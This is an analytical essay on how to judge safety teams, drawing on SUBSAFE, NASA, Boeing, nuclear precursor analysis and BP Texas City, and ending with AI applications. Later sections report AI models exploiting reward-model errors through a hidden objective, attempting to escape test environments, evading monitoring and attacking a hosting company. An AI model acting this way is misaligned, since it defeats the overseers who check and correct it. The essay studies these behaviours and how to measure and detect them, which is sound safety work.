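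Everyone knew when the Y2K bug would strike and who was responsible for each computer, so blame would have been easy to assign. An AI company's safety team usually tries to prevent disasters with no known date, which may happen years after a budget cut, when the person responsible for the cut has left. Because averted harm is hard to see, companies can spend too much or too little on preventing it, depending on whom people would blame for a failure.

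Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and almost nobody had seriously evaluated the spending. *A precautionary tale* (2002) had already noted the lack of discussion and found that people mostly justified the expense as being "on the safe side". In AI safety, the online post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* has since presented the repairs as a success.

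### Better evidence than the quiet New Year

Engineers could see some of what would have happened without repairs by setting an unrepaired system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which about 83 used dates. Thomas quotes a report that 4% of those had faults, or about three controllers. Kraft considered all of them critical, because it would have to destroy any food it couldn't be sure was properly cooked.

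Tests also showed, without anyone having to wait for an accident, that some of the fears were exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, the estimate based on test results was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

The tests couldn't show how much harm a fault would do before someone repaired it, and Quiggin's case for waiting depended mainly on that. Often the harm would have been very small. The US government's Y2K council found that over 70% of companies had Y2K glitches before 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them.

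But waiting works only if people notice the failure in time. From January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests that estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Some high-risk women were told they needed no further tests. Thomas recounts that the fault was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

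## What do the safety organisations of submarines, spacecraft and airliners show?

The US Navy lost a submarine about every three years until 1963, when it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It has not lost a submarine certified under that programme since. Accident counts are usually weak evidence about a preventive team, but the Navy's earlier losses were frequent enough to make this record informative. NASA and Boeing also employed people to catch dangerous flaws, yet NASA lost two space shuttles and two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Official inquiries found that the people checking safety at both organisations depended on the people they were checking.

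### How SUBSAFE works

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the boat. They found 14% were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

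Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the Navy thinks at least one joint then failed, water flooded the engine room, and spray on the electrical equipment shut down the reactor. In the Navy's account, ice then blocked the air system that should have brought the boat to the surface. Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, is less certain. He notes in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that a leak at that depth should have made a loud noise, but that recordings of the sinking do not contain one.

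The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident. Its only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate group of engineers, the technical authority, sets the safety requirements and must approve any exception a programme manager wants. A third office, for safety and quality assurance, audits everyone's compliance.

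Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence for its safety to a senior official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. The programme manager or either office can stop the process until the problem is resolved. For a new submarine, the official who signs is the executive in charge of submarine programmes, so the final signature isn't independent. But he can't sign until both offices agree.

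The evidence has to be written down, and even a perfect weld does not count without a record. Workers record and sign for each weld, test and inspection, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. According to NAVSEA, the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, the records go back as far as the source of the metal. Anyone who opens a certified system also has to document what they did, restore the system to its certified condition, and sign for that.

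Auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine when it leaves the shipyard. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

Even this system decayed. In the mid-1980s, after audits found discrepancies and several certified components failed, senior reviewers found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had made the safety and quality office independent only in 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began, partly to strengthen compliance. No certified submarine had sunk, so a board that looked only at sinkings would have seen no sign of trouble.

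### How much of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE?

According to official figures from both Sullivan and NAVSEA, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between the First World War and 1963, and has lost only one since. USS *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 men, for reasons that remain unknown. It was not SUBSAFE-certified, and NAVSEA says that no certified submarine has ever been lost.

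At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy should have expected about 20 in the next 60 years. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is

e⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. It is fairer to include *Scorpion*, since the earlier figure covers the whole fleet. The chance of one loss or none is still only about four in 100 million, so luck can't explain the improvement.

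SUBSAFE may not explain all of this. Cox warns that the number of losses depends on whether one includes, for example, submarines that the Navy later raised. Excluding those hit by American fire, his list describes 18 commissioned submarines that accidents sank or wrecked while they were under way between 1915 and 1963. Sorting these losses by cause shows how many SUBSAFE might have prevented.

| Cause of loss, 1915–63 | Submarines | Within SUBSAFE's purpose? |
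|---|---|---|
| Flooding, or sinking on a test dive | 5 | Yes |
| Collision | 5 | Mostly not |
| Running aground | 5 | Mostly not |
| Fire and battery explosion | 1 | No |
| Unknown | 2 | Unclear |

Eleven of the 18 losses came from collisions, groundings and a fire. The Navy has stopped losing submarines in these ways too, but a programme that checks welds and valves can't stop a captain from hitting another ship, so something else must have made submarines safer. Nuclear submarines spend most of their time under water, away from other ships, and navigation has improved. At least six of the 18 losses also happened during the Second World War, and the Navy hasn't fought a world war since.

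SUBSAFE may still have helped in some of these accidents, because a submarine that can surface with a damaged hull is more likely to survive. In 2005, USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One man died and 25 were injured, but the submarine surfaced and the Navy repaired it. Nobody knows whether a submarine built to 1960 standards would have surfaced.

The case for SUBSAFE is weaker when only the accidents it was designed to prevent are counted. The Navy had five such losses in 49 years, but four of them happened before the United States entered the Second World War, to submarines of much older design. The only one from 1946 to 1963 was *Thresher*. At that rate of one in 18 years, the Navy should have expected 3.3 losses over the next 60 years, with about a 4% chance of none. The rate for the full 49 years would imply about six losses and about a 0.2% chance of none.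 Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence for SUBSAFE, because the 18-year period ends with the accident that led to the programme.

Modern technology isn't enough to prevent submarine losses. The Soviet Union and then Russia lost several nuclear submarines after 1968, including the *Kursk* in 2000. But most of the accidents Cox lists for them were fires, explosions or collisions, so they are better evidence of the two navies' general standards than of SUBSAFE's effect.

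The inspection results from *Thresher* are probably better evidence for SUBSAFE than the loss record is. About one in seven of the joints that inspectors tested was substandard, and the submarine went to sea anyway. Under SUBSAFE, the technical authority would have had to approve those faults before it could dive, and the programme manager couldn't have waived the tests to save time.

### NASA's silent safety staff

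The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned the night before the launch that cold weather could stiffen the seals. Managers at the company and at Marshall rejected a delay.

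Nobody had invited a safety representative to that discussion. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony before it noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program".

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. Most of the safety staff worked at NASA's space centres, but at Kennedy and Marshall they reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut their numbers as it launched more flights, apparently because it thought a shuttle in routine operation needed less checking.

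The safety staff missed a warning in NASA's data. The boosters' main joints had only one O-ring problem during the shuttle's first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the missions had one. Nobody plotted the trend, and Marshall's director of quality later said it would have been obvious if they had put the data together. Most of the paperwork also described the joint as having a working backup seal, although NASA had decided in 1982 that it didn't.

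The commission blamed the safety staff's weakness partly on their dependence on the programme, but the staff also contributed to it themselves. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring the centres to report most flight-safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, at the request of the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center, who wanted to streamline the system. Making the safety office independent would not have helped much if it had still made that request.

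### What had changed by the loss of *Columbia*

The *Challenger* commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office within months. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of that office never got direct authority over the safety staff at the centres, and the programmes still funded those staff. In 1990, Congress's audit agency concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and recommended funding it centrally, but NASA did not do so.

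In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The damaged shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. This time, safety staff attended the important meetings, but the investigation board found that they had been "largely silent".

NASA's shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so it could decide how much checking it wanted, and the checkers depended on it for their jobs. One manager at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. The safety staff couldn't afford much analysis of their own, so in a dispute even brave staff had to accept the programme's figures or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

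Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers refused and then expected the engineers to show that the shuttle was in danger, which they couldn't do without the pictures. The board said NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". The engineers had to rely on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for. Their findings took 40 minutes to present at one meeting, but the managers in charge of the flight heard a three-minute version.

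The programme also controlled exceptions to its own safety rules. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review. The board contrasted this with SUBSAFE, which grants few exceptions and doesn't let programme managers approve their own.

The board explains persuasively how warnings got lost, but its findings are weaker evidence that the safety office's dependence caused the accident. NASA flew 87 missions between the two disasters without losing a shuttle, and its safety staff were dependent in much the same way throughout. Investigators who search any large organisation after an accident will also find faults, and some of those faults will exist at organisations that haven't had an accident.

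The board compared NASA with three other organisations, but it chose ones known for their safety. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies the US Air Force's rockets before launch. The board credited this checking for the Air Force's launch failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Much of that gap may exist because the Air Force used more mature rockets or spent more on each launch. The board doesn't say how many launches the figures cover.

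### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia board wanted NASA to copy the Navy's separation of powers. Board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A separate recommendation gave the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

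NASA was slow to act on this. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which NASA had set up to monitor its progress, reported a year after the accident that the new authority was still being planned and was "a long time away from evaluation". Astronomy reported that, by June 2005, the group thought NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations required before the shuttle could fly again. The other three were all technical, such as preventing foam and ice from hitting the shuttle.

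This is only limited evidence that the reorganisation worked, because the relevant recommendation asked only for "a detailed plan" for the new authority, as the Return to Flight Task Group's *Public Meeting June 2005* (2005) shows. Even an excellent plan could not show whether the people it was supposed to protect would be safe from being overruled in practice.

Seven of the group's 25 members, including Crippen and Daniel, published a much harsher assessment in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005). They warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) quotes their view that the effort "was not effectively led or managed". They thought NASA had set unrealistic deadlines and cut technical corners to meet them, which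 the inquiries had already criticised. The first flight after the accident, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers with formal warrants, as the Navy does. By 2007, it had moved the authority to engineering and safety officers at its centres, who could appeal against a programme manager's decision through their own chain of command, up to the head of the agency.

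In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both voted against the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely that July.

In 1986, the senior officials responsible for the launch never heard the engineers' objections. In 2006, Griffin knew about the objections when he made the decision and had to take responsibility for rejecting them. The flight was safe, but one safe flight doesn't show that he was right. By the standards of the first section, NASA had moved from weak advisory authority to something like mandatory review, but it hadn't given its safety officers a veto.

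The shuttle flew 22 times between the *Columbia* accident and its retirement in 2011, and every crew came home. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 68%

so the record is what one would expect even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

### The Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

Boeing's case involves a different kind of dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that every new airliner is safe, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs and test results on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA appointed them individually at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. It then authorised Boeing to run a unit that selected and managed them. An engineer in the unit was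 supposed to judge Boeing's designs as the FAA would, but Boeing decided her pay and promotion.

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In its final form, the software relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both times MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down and the plane crashed, killing 346 people in total.

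Boeing's engineers had known about the danger. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of them had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

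Before *Challenger*, NASA's safety staff didn't notice the trend, whereas Boeing had the knowledge but didn't pass it to the regulator. An internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the committee published, suggests one reason. Among the employees who acted for the FAA and answered the survey, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that such pressure affected MCAS. An international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure in 2019, and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly.

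Giving all the work back to the FAA might not have solved the problem. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. An outside checker can also be reluctant to cause an expensive delay.

### What changed at Boeing, and how it worked

Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019, and the company set up a new safety organisation. Boeing also made its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of mainly to the business managers of each aircraft programme. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, prohibited companies from interfering with those employees, and restricted what the FAA could delegate.

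The same law created a panel of experts to review the results. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising its certification unit, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance when setting salaries. It also found that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.

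A month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight over Oregon, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that workers had removed the panel in Boeing's factory and refitted it without four bolts, and it blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had no record of the removal, although its procedures required one. SUBSAFE's rule about opening certified systems is meant to prevent this sort of gap, but the accident shows that such a rule isn't enough if workers don't follow it.

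The door accident was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether engineers can now object to a dangerous design. A more relevant case is the $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time.

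That happened about three years after Congress banned such interference. But someone in the unit refused, and the FAA found out. Without knowing how often this happened before 2019, nobody can tell whether the case shows that pressure persisted or that people had become more willing to resist and report it. Later the same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for individual aircraft, which suggests it thought the company had improved.

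### Authority without independence, and independence without authority

| | SUBSAFE | NASA before *Columbia* | Boeing before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could excuse a breach of the rules | A separate technical authority | Mainly the shuttle programme | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing's employees |
| Who paid the checkers | The Navy, with relative protection from budget pressure | Largely the programmes they checked | Boeing |
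| What happened if they said no | Certification stopped until someone resolved the problem | The programme could usually go ahead | They could refuse to sign, but their managers controlled their careers |
| What happened if evidence was missing | No certification | Engineers had to prove there was a danger | Boeing could rely on untested assumptions about pilots |

The Navy's safety organisation had both independence and authority, while NASA's and Boeing's each lacked one of them. After *Challenger*, NASA had a separate safety office at headquarters, but it had little power over launches. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could refuse to approve a design, but they weren't independent of the company seeking approval. The two cases suggest that independence and authority do little good without each other, and that a separate budget matters because it pays for the analysis a checker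 needs to win an argument.

The last row of the table may be as important as the others. A submarine programme manager whose paperwork is incomplete has to find what's missing or wait. *Columbia*'s flight went on as planned despite incomplete evidence, and the engineers had to make the case for changing it. If a product can't launch without specified evidence, a safety team with modest powers may therefore achieve more than a stronger team that has to prove harm each time.

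But SUBSAFE has other advantages that a company might not be able to copy. It guards against one well-understood danger, and engineers can specify in advance what a sound weld looks like. The Navy also isn't racing competitors to sell submarines. A company building frontier technology often doesn't know which tests would reveal the worst danger, so its safety team may have no equivalent requirements to enforce.

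Three cases can't show how much difference any of these arrangements makes on average. All three are famous because of their outcomes, and investigators rarely examine the safety office of an organisation that has had no accident. Suppose that 90 out of 100 organisations pay their safety staff from the budgets of the projects they check, and that this has no effect on safety. About nine out of ten accidents will still happen at those 90 organisations, and most inquiries will report that the safety staff were not independent. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how common such arrangements are among organisations that had no accident, and none of these inquiries tried to find that out.

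## What can be measured instead of accidents?

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether a safety team works, so a company has to measure something that happens more often. It can analyse near misses, count small harms, score the team's forecasts, plant faults for the team to find, or record what the team advised and what managers then did. Each method tests only part of how a team's knowledge affects outcomes, and a company that relies on the wrong one can be most confident in its safety shortly before a disaster.

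### How close did a nuclear plant come to a meltdown?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly wants to prevent damage to reactor cores, which almost never happens. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, it set up a programme to study precursors to such damage, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators have to report certain faults and mishaps, and a government laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports. Analysts study the rest, using a model of the plant if necessary. The model contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analysts mark whatever broke as failed, leave every other failure at its usual probability,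 and recalculate. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a storm cuts an imaginary plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the staff won't restore power before the core overheats. The conditional probability is

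0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. If one generator was already out of service for repairs, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Both storms will most likely pass without damage, but the second is 50 times as dangerous.

In 1996, a transformer at the Catawba nuclear plant failed during a storm while an emergency generator was down for maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability of core damage at about one in 500. The commission can also score a hidden fault that never led to an emergency, by calculating how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant was found to have a damaged reactor lid, as well as safety equipment that might not have worked when needed. The commission estimated that these faults added about one in 170 to the probability of core damage.

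The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. Its July 2024 list contains no significant precursors after Davis-Besse. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a typical recent year. Operators filed 165 reports, analysts examined 24 of the events, and the final list for the year contained ten precursors, including one for which operators had filed no report. When one of the South Texas reactors lost outside power in July 2024, the probability of core damage was about one in 250,000.

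The programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, which gives researchers far more to study than the accident record does. But counting them can give a misleading picture of risk, because two of the events made up about 65% of the total risk. Preventing the other 72 would have removed only about a third of it.

The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the models. Most of the plant models leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. The commission added earthquakes to all the models only in 2017 and high winds only in 2020, so scores from different years are harder to compare.

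The commission found no statistically significant rise in precursors over the decade, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that its oversight remained effective. With about seven precursors a year, chance alone causes large swings. In a simple comparison of the two halves of the decade, the second half would need about 60% more precursors than the first for the difference to be statistically significant. A flat trend also doesn't show what would have happened with weaker oversight. And eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspectors' findings, so the count may partly reflect how hard inspectors look.

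An AI company can't yet copy the calculation, because nobody has a tested model of the steps by which an incident, such as an AI agent escaping a test environment, could lead to a catastrophe. It could use a cruder measure, such as the number of independent safeguards that remained between each incident and serious harm.

### The refinery with the excellent injury rate

Small harms are easier to count than big accidents. American companies usually calculate the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, by multiplying the number of injuries by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked. Many people treat a low rate as a sign that a big accident is unlikely. The idea goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody.

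In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a senior executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows that other figures had been getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment at the Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better recording could explain some of that rise, but the refinery's equipment was also out of action more often. In August 2004, the site's process safety manager told its managers that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from fires, explosions and leaks that year. BP's leaders considered stepping in but didn't, because the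 injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, CBS News reported. The US Department of Energy (2007) also concluded that injury rates had given BP false confidence, and applied that lesson to its own sites. CBS News quoted the Chemical Safety Board's finding that government inspectors had concentrated on workplaces with many injuries and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

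The rate of small harms can indicate the risk of large ones only if they share causes. BP misjudged its risk of an explosion because it relied on its injury rate, and most injuries have different causes from explosions. For example, a campaign about seat belts and ladders can reduce injuries without fixing a broken gauge on a tower.

At Texas City, abnormal start-ups were a much better warning sign than injuries. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its gauge in over three quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for more than an hour in nearly half. The explosion began the same way, but operators hadn't reported those earlier start-ups. Eight earlier incidents had also involved the same vent system, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

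An AI company could make the same mistake with user complaints. Complaints about rude or false answers may fall while the company's AI agents get better at evading its monitoring, since fixing the answers does little to prevent the evasion.

### Scoring what the team predicted

A team that tests AI models should be able to say roughly what the next model will be able to do. If it writes its forecasts down as probabilities, someone can score them later. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

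Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose a safety team made five forecasts before its company finished training a model.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
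|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a new security flaw in a test browser | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Finishes a programming task that takes an expert a week | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Copies itself to another server in a test | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Helps a novice complete a difficult laboratory procedure | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Evades the company's monitoring in a test | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.91, so the score is 0.91 / 5 ≈ 0.18. Someone who said 60% every time would have scored 0.24. With only five forecasts, the team's better score could easily be luck. But 70% of the team's total error comes from the laboratory forecast, which suggests the team should learn more about biology.

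The score rewards honesty. If the team really believes that an event has probability q but reports p, it should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The team's report doesn't affect the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating a danger to get attention or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of very rare events from bad ones. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, a team that forecasts 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, while a team that calls it impossible can expect 0.0100. That difference is too small to detect in practice, even though the second team is making a serious mistake.

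A forecast from Texas City shows other limits. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. The warning was right, but it didn't prevent the deaths. If "probably" meant 80%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.04, and if it meant 60%, the score is 0.16, so forecasters should use numbers. But a good score wouldn't have required much insight. According to the Chemical Safety Board, 23 workers had died there since 1974, an average of one every 16 months. If each death had come from a separate accident, that record alone would have justified a forecast of about two in three.

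### Planting faults for people to find

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, so nobody can judge them by how many they catch. Many airports use software that occasionally adds an image of a bomb or another banned item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer reports the item, then displays a message that it was a test.

An airport security officer's detection rate is the share of planted bomb images that she finds. If she finds 180 out of 200, her rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. Records of real bombs could not provide as precise an estimate, and if she misses a real one, the airport may never find out. Someone also has to count her false alarms, because an officer could find every bomb by stopping every bag.

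The planted images have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who has learned to recognise badly edited pictures might get a high score and still miss a bomb. People also become less inclined to report a threat when threats are rare. The planted images help counter this by making threats more common, but an officer's score may then not reflect how well they would do at an airport that doesn't use them.

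Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tried something similar in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. For example, the model had learned from its training documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective.

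The three successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model as a customer would. This suggests that safety testers need more than a customer's access, although a single failure is weak evidence. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

The exercise may also have been easier than a real investigation. The training data included documents describing the errors that the model exploited, and there might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident. Planted faults can only show whether a team misses the kinds of danger that somebody has already imagined.

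### Keeping a record of decisions

A team may find every planted fault and still have no influence on what managers do. A company can check for influence by keeping a log of what managers planned to do, what the team advised, and what the managers then did. Managers have to write down the plan before they hear the advice, because otherwise they may later remember having intended the safer option from the start.

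Suppose a team reviews 40 launches in a year and asks for changes to ten, and managers change six. Its advice has a 60% acceptance rate. But if the log shows that two of those six launches would have been delayed anyway because a data centre wasn't ready, the team can take credit for at most four.

The Chemical Safety Board's investigators reconstructed some entries of this kind from BP's e-mails and presentations. In late 2004, BP's refining executives ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005. The head of the Texas City refinery objected that the cut was too deep and asked for money for safety and maintenance. The executives restored less than half of the money they had cut. In February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, the refinery's managers asked for another $41 million in the following year's budget.

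The executives had called the cut a "challenge", so they may already have expected to give some of the money back. If so, the objection had less effect than a reader would infer from the log, where it appears to have worked at least in part.

Recording advice only as "accepted" or "rejected" can hide how much of it was followed. In March 2004, BP's internal auditors listed four failings that were common across the company, including poor leadership on safety. The head of refining told his managers to concentrate on just one, that people often broke basic safety rules. A simple log would have recorded that he accepted the auditors' advice, although he left most of it aside.

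A log of warnings and decisions kept from the start, unlike one reconstructed after a disaster, would include the times when managers ignored a warning and nothing bad happened. But a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. A team may also have influence even if few recorded decisions change, because managers who expect it to object may drop their riskiest plans before anyone writes them down.

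### What does a rising number of AI incidents mean?

By October 2026, no AI system had caused a catastrophe, but reports of lesser incidents had become common. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them, including attempts to escape test environments, hijack websites and evade monitoring. That figure is second-hand, and it combines internal tests with real-world events.

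The number of incidents a company reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share noticed

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in one year and cause an incident in 0.1% of them. The company detects 20% of these incidents, so it reports 200. The next year, the agents carry out five million tasks, the incident rate halves to 0.05%, and the company detects 60% of incidents because its monitoring has improved. It now reports 1,500 incidents, more than seven times as many, although each task has become safer. The true number of incidents has also risen, but only from 1,000 to 2,500, because the agents carry out five times as many tasks. The reported count therefore exaggerates the increase, which the company would hide if it published only the incident rate.

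A company knows how many tasks its agents carry out, and it can estimate the share of incidents it notices by planting test incidents. It can also run this year's monitoring software on last year's records to count the incidents the old software missed. If the new software finds as many incidents per task in last year's records as in this year's, any increase in the recorded rate came from better monitoring.

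Monitoring software misses many faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of faults. Serious incidents are harder to overlook, so a rise in their number is better evidence of growing danger than a rise in the total number of incidents.

A rate is more informative than a count, because a count grows with the number of runs. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs. But the rate still depends on how tempting the test makes an escape, so it can be compared only with other models' rates in the same test.

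Even the definition of an incident isn't settled. The July 2026 attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on the software-hosting company Hugging Face could count as one incident or as hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as an open problem. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), EU rules for financial firms offer one way to handle this, which is to group computer incidents that share a root cause.

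The number of reported incidents also depends on how the law defines them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only if they led to harm, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so makes a catastrophe more likely, even if no one has been hurt. An incident could appear in California's figures but not in the EU's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor, a public database, collects news reports, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, so its numbers may rise simply because journalists become more interested in AI.

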